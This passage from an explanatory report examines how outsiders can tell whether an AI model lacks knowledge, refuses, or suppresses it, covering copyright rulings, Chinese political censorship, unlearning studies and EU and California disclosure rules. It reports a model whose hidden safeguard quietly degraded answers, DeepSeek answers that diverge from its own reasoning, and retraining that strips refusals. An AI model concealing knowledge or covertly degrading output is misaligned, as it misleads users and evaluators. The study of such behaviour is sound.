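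Commentators disagree about how much training the judgment allows. European law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Meese reports that the court applied it to the preparation of training data but not to training itself. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the judgment permits training under the exception as long as the model doesn't memorise the works. If Open Future is right, a developer could keep lyrics in the training text and try to prevent memorisation, for instance by deleting repeated copies. If the exception never covers training, the developer would have to license the lyrics or leave them out.

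The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case involving Suno, which makes a music generator. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* (2026) reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works "as parameters or other data structures inside the model" and to stop offering that model in Germany, with a penalty of €250,000 per breach. According to Conventus Law, the court reasoned that the works are embodied in the model's parameters and that fixing a work in probability values still counts as reproducing it. Suno could retrain its model without the six works or try to make the model unlearn them. It could also withdraw the model from Germany, which would again leave the weights unchanged.

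Other courts may not follow the Munich ruling. Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* reports that in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London found no infringement because the model, an image generator, did not store the copyrighted images. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to decide that a model contains a copy only if someone can extract the work easily. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, including Anthropic, but had no clients by July 2026.) Under such a rule, a developer would gain little legal benefit from removing a work rather than suppressing it well. A model with a novel still in its weights might not count as containing a copy if only a determined expert could extract it.

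The European Union's highest court has its first case on generative AI, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google, but it may not rule on training. Szpunar, the court's Advocate General, advised it on 3 November in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026). According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), Szpunar recommended rejecting the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar still gave a view on training, which according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) was that the text-mining exception usually covers it if the developer has lawful access to the works and doesn't use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have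 to. If it adopts this one, developers will have a strong reason to leave pirated books out of their training text and less reason to leave out lawfully accessible ones.

### Political facts in Chinese models

The Chinese government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies that offer it to the public to train on data from lawful sources, and prohibit output that incites subversion of the state. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, gives more detailed rules. It bars companies from collecting text from a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, and requires them to filter such material out of the text they do collect. Its list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

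TC260-003 also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history. When a Chinese model gives no information about a sensitive event, the developer may therefore have filtered the event out of the training text, trained the model to refuse, or done both.

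Studies of DeepSeek's open-weight models mostly point to suppression. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that tended to skip its usual reasoning on sensitive topics and give answers matching the Chinese government's position. DeepSeek built this model by further training Meta's Llama 3.3, so Meta chose the pretraining text. The missing answers must therefore come largely from the later training, not from filtering the pretraining text under Chinese rules.

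In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to undo the suppression, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics. The training examples contained factual answers, so R1 1776's answers on those topics don't prove that the facts were already in R1. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 largely answered sensitive questions, but some refusals came back when they tested a compressed copy, so Perplexity's training seems to have hidden the tendency to refuse without fully removing it.

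*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. Twelve, or just under 2%, produced an error or an empty reply. More often, the model's final answer differed from its reasoning, especially when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that might mobilise people. For some types of prompt, the final answers tended to drop words related to facts, transparency and governance, and the researchers also found officially aligned framing in their place. A model that mentions something in its reasoning but omits it from its answer still has the information.

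A model's probabilities can also reveal knowledge that is missing from its answers. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) covers 31 facts on eight sensitive topics. In the paper, an eight-billion-parameter model rated the true statement that the government used the army against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989 as far more probable than three false ones, such as that the gathering was a patriotic celebration. Filtering had clearly not removed that fact from the model.

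The same model rated the true claim that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre well below false alternatives, such as the claim that Chinese schools discuss it openly. That could be suppression, but the model may also have learned this separate fact poorly. Text that people can publish in China would seldom describe the censorship, so a model trained on a lot of it could miss the fact even if its developer filtered nothing.

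*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured willingness rather than knowledge. It tested how often 19 models complied with requests about 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that Taiwan is independent in practice, and with requests about harmless political claims. For ten models, compliance was less than ten percentage points lower on the China-critical requests. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the low scores of two Chinese developers to political censorship, and found that some of the blocking came from the provider, not the model. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

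By March 2026, researchers were confident enough that such knowledge survives to use it in their experiments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored Chinese models as ready-made examples of models that contain knowledge they don't reveal. Knowledge of famous events such as Tiananmen plausibly survives because they appear in so much foreign text that a filter would struggle to catch every mention. A local protest described on only a few Chinese pages would be much easier to filter out, but none of these studies had an unfiltered model for comparison to check whether this had happened.

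### Declaration and evidence

Political removal is the most openly declared of the three, though mainly by the government that requires it. The 5% limit on sources is public, but it doesn't show what a particular company filtered out. Developers announce their privacy filters in a sentence or two, but they rarely announce that they have removed a copyrighted work from a model. Most of what the public knows about copyright removals comes from court documents.

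Outsiders have tested political suppression best, because they can download the Chinese models and examine them. They have found that the models still contain knowledge of well-known facts. For privacy, Google's check on Gemma 3 covers only memorised passages, and the clearest evidence about a blocked name came from a fault in OpenAI's tool. In the copyright cases, courts have looked for protected text in models only to establish that it was there. Anthropic has to certify in writing to the authors' lawyers that it has destroyed the pirated files. No comparable certificate exists for the lyrics in GPT-4o, and if OpenAI loses its appeal, GEMA will need some way to tell whether the lyrics have been removed from the model or are only being kept out of its output.

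## What outsiders can and cannot check

How much outsiders can establish about a gap in a model's knowledge depends on what the developer lets them examine.

| What outsiders have | Evidence that it does not answer | Evidence that it does not know | Evidence that its developer meant it not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model, through its maker's service | Good, if safeguards are visible | Weak | The developer's statements only |
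| A version trained not to refuse | Good | Fair | The developer's statements only |
| Downloadable weights | Good | Strong | The developer's statements only |
| Weights and the full training text | Good | Strong, often with the cause | Good, if the developer also describes its filter |
| A filtered and an unfiltered model trained alike | Good | Strong, with the cause | Good, but for that pair only |

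### Closed models

People who can use a model only through its maker's service can't change anything except the questions they ask. Rewording a question or telling the model to guess can reveal that some failures are refusals, but Gekhman and colleagues found that even 1,000 failed attempts don't prove a model lacks the knowledge. With this access, the best evidence of missing knowledge is a near-chance score on multiple-choice questions, which assumes that the model itself is answering.

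A hidden safeguard can make a model's answers an unreliable guide to what it knows. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that altered its responses, without notice, when Anthropic's systems flagged possible distillation, the use of a model's answers to train another model. Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations. Anthropic apologised and said it would now visibly redirect such requests to Opus 4.8. Although the safeguard targeted copying rather than weapons or hacking, a tester who triggered it could not have told a deliberately worsened answer from a gap in knowledge. However, attackers may find visible safeguards easier to probe.

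### Helpful-only versions

Developers can test a helpful-only version of a model, which they have trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If the released model won't answer a question about a pathogen and the helpful-only version answers it correctly, the released model was probably refusing. If both fail, refusal is an unlikely explanation. Switching off the safeguard classifiers isn't enough to rule out refusal, because the model itself may have learned to refuse in training.

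Helpful-only versions let Anthropic largely rule out refusal as the reason for the gaps in Claude Opus 4's knowledge of bioweapons, but they couldn't reveal the actual reason. A helpful-only version normally shares its pretraining with the released model, so it has the same gaps whether they came from a filter, an early data cutoff or a lack of space in the weights. Unlearning is harder to detect this way because the result depends on when the developer applied it. Both versions will seem to lack the knowledge if unlearning came before they diverged, but only the released one will if it came afterwards.

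Outsiders depend on the developer for access to a helpful-only version of a model. The AISI had an early version of Opus 5 for its hacking tests in 2026, but an early version isn't necessarily helpful-only and may already refuse some requests. Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree, in its safety chapter, to give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version if one exists.

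### Downloadable weights

Testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission or classifiers. They can read the probability the model gives to each answer, train a probe on its internal states, or restore altered neurons as Shone and Dunlap did. They can also run a relearning test, but critics have shown that some versions teach the model the answers.

Retraining on harmless text avoids most of that objection, because such text is unlikely to teach a model the answers. EleutherAI did this with unrelated Wikipedia articles.

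If no test recovers the knowledge, that is strong evidence that the model lacks it, but it doesn't show why. For example, anyone can examine OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but the reason for their gaps is still unknown.

### An open training text

If a developer also publishes the training text, outsiders can check whether a fact was ever in it. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) did this for OLMo-7B, which the non-profit institute Ai2 pretrained on Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens. They used a search index to count how often two names, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other.

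The same search for "Weghorst" and "Argentina" would help distinguish between several explanations for a missing answer. If the names never occur together, the model probably had no chance to learn about the goals. If they occur together thousands of times and the model still can't answer, the problem is in storage, recall or later training. The count is only a guide, because a passage can contain both names without mentioning a goal, and a report might call Weghorst "the substitute". The search also has to cover every stage of training. Krishnan and colleagues left out OLMo's later fine-tuning text because Dolma supplied nearly all the occurrences, but that may not be true for a rare fact.

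Krishnan and colleagues tested whether facts that appear often are harder to unlearn. They sorted capitals, book authors and a mixed set of Wikipedia facts by how often they appear in Dolma, and took 100 frequent and 100 rare facts from each set. The typical frequent fact appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one. They applied unlearning to one group at a time and measured the result with two tests. In one, the model answered reworded questions. In the other, it was given a question with its answer, and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false".

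For the same loss of general usefulness, the model forgot rare facts more thoroughly than frequent ones, as measured by both its written answers and a true-or-false test. With frequent facts, its written answers sometimes got much worse while its true-or-false score stayed at 99% or above. Such a model might no longer name Paris as the capital of France but would still recognise it as correct. A tester who used only one of these measures would conclude that unlearning had worked or that it had done almost nothing, depending on which one they chose.

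The apparent harm from unlearning also depended on the measure. The model got worse at answering unrelated questions, but its scores didn't fall on short versions of two standard benchmarks, which compare the probabilities of given answers.

Famous capitals differ from obscure ones in more than frequency, so Krishnan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 invented people. They trained four small models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on biographies of these people, showing one group ten times as often as the others. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about the people. In the smallest model, the score on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers gave that model the start of a biography to complete, it kept about 20 points more accuracy on employers for the people it had seen often. Larger models suppressed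 the answers while keeping more of the biographies. Training a model to reply "I don't know" left its ability to complete biographies at 98% or higher.

The unlearning used only questions, so it isn't surprising that some of the biographies survived. The difference between the two groups is more informative, because both had the same treatment. It also suggests that a tester who checks for forgotten knowledge with famous facts may find more of it than one who uses obscure facts. Details about weapons are probably closer to the obscure facts, so OLMo's memory of capitals may lead us to overestimate how many of those details would survive.

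Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) notes that this kind of analysis is effectively impossible when the pretraining data is unknown, as it is for most language models. Openly released pretraining data can show that a fact is absent, but to show that someone deliberately removed it, outsiders also need the data as it was before filtering or a description of the filter.

### What matched pairs add

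EleutherAI's filtered and unfiltered models meet that condition because EleutherAI started from a public collection of web text and described its filter. The filtered models' lack of knowledge about dual-use biology therefore has a known cause and a stated purpose, so this evidence covers all three claims.

Outsiders can check a comparison fully only if they can examine both models. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot published the scores of both versions but released only the one with reduced hacking skills, so outsiders have to trust Moonshot's scores for the other.

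### What European law requires

Without the training text or a matched pair, outsiders must rely on what developers disclose. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, open-weight or closed, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form the summary must take. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

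The form gives developers little room to report that they filtered out dangerous knowledge. One field covers the removal of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. Most writing about virology or software flaws is legal, so a developer that removed it would have nothing to enter there. The European Commission also excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", which seems to cover Microsoft's decision to discard football results. It says it designed the form to keep providers' precise data curation methods confidential. Providers can add any other information about data processing in a final, optional field.

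The form mentions the Code of Practice only in connection with copyright. The code's safety chapter is more relevant, since it lists filtering training data as a possible safety measure. Signatories must describe the measures they use in reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The public may see only a summary of these reports.

### What the European filings contain

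OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI says it filters out personal information and may use keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files to guard against illegal content. The summary doesn't mention chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber material. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) also describes data "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and is no more specific about weapons or hacking.

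Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is slightly more concrete. It lists pornographic content, violent content and content that breaks laws on child sexual abuse material as things Google may filter out. This single document covers at least eight Gemini models. Much of its wording also appears in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, so the legal duty produced almost no new information about filtering.

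Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July 2026, covers the removal of illegal content in one sentence, which lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic announced that month that it had intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but the summary doesn't mention this. Anthropic may have complied fully with the form, which covers the data a developer used, not the exercises it left out. Still, the omission shows that the lack of any mention of a deliberate gap in a filing is very weak evidence that no gap exists.

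None of the four companies used the optional field. OpenAI and Anthropic marked it as not applicable, and Google and SpacexAI left it blank.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. By early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 of them, plus 46 models that the group thought needed a summary but couldn't find one for. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Opus 5 got a C and a D+. The best grades went mainly to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The grades reflect how well a summary meets the AI Act's requirements, so a high grade doesn't necessarily mean the developer explained its safety filtering.

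The gpt-oss models are on the list of missing summaries. OpenAI's clearest public statement about removing weapons knowledge is in the gpt-oss model card, which it published voluntarily.

In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticised phrases such as "may use", which leave readers unsure whether a company took a step for a particular model. The group also found that most providers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so researchers can't reliably search even the public part of the training text. If they do find a page in the archive, the developer might still have filtered it out before training.

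### What California requires

California's AB 2013 comes closer to requiring developers to explain why they filtered their data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024). In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the summary includes whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and the intended purpose. Outsiders could reasonably expect a developer that removed weapons knowledge for safety to give that as a purpose.

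OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words and covers all the company's publicly available systems. OpenAI writes that it processes its datasets with "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. It mentions efforts to reduce personal information but doesn't give safety as a purpose, although OpenAI had already acknowledged the weapons filter for GPT-4o. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's filing as more structured. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), both companies gave broad descriptions and left out details of particular datasets.

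California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since the same date, covers catastrophic risks, including help with CBRN weapons. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. For each new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A company that relies on filtering might describe it there, but the act doesn't specifically require developers to say what they removed. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers more reason to believe a developer that says it filtered its data. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

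### The arguments over secrecy

Companies' main public argument for secrecy is competition. xAI, since renamed SpacexAI, sued to block AB 2013, California's law on AI training data transparency. The company considers the required disclosures trade secrets and compelled speech, according to Sokhansanj (2026) in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Sokhansanj calls the law's demands modest. The choice of training text can be a real competitive advantage, as Microsoft's small Phi models suggest, and a detailed account of a filter would reveal part of that choice.

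Copyright gives companies another reason to say little, because a precise list of what a developer removed would help show what it had collected and what it kept. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

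The strongest safety argument against publishing what was removed is that a list could guide someone who wants to find the material. The WMDP benchmark uses proxy questions for much the same reason. EleutherAI says it could be fairly open about its work because its filter targeted proxies rather than truly dangerous knowledge. A company that filters for dangerous knowledge itself couldn't safely publish its list of terms or the documents it flagged.

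But that argument doesn't justify withholding everything about a filter. EleutherAI complains that developers who report safety filtering don't describe their methods, how much text they removed or how much the filtering changed what the model could do. Publishing figures for the last two would do little to help an attacker find the missing material. Test scores with and without the filter do carry some risk, because they also show how much skill remains. Without them, though, nobody outside the company can distinguish a filter that works from one that does almost nothing.

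Confidential reports to a regulator, as under the EU's code, avoid most of these dangers. They may let the AI Office judge whether a filter works, but they don't help independent researchers, who would need the details to compare different developers' filters.
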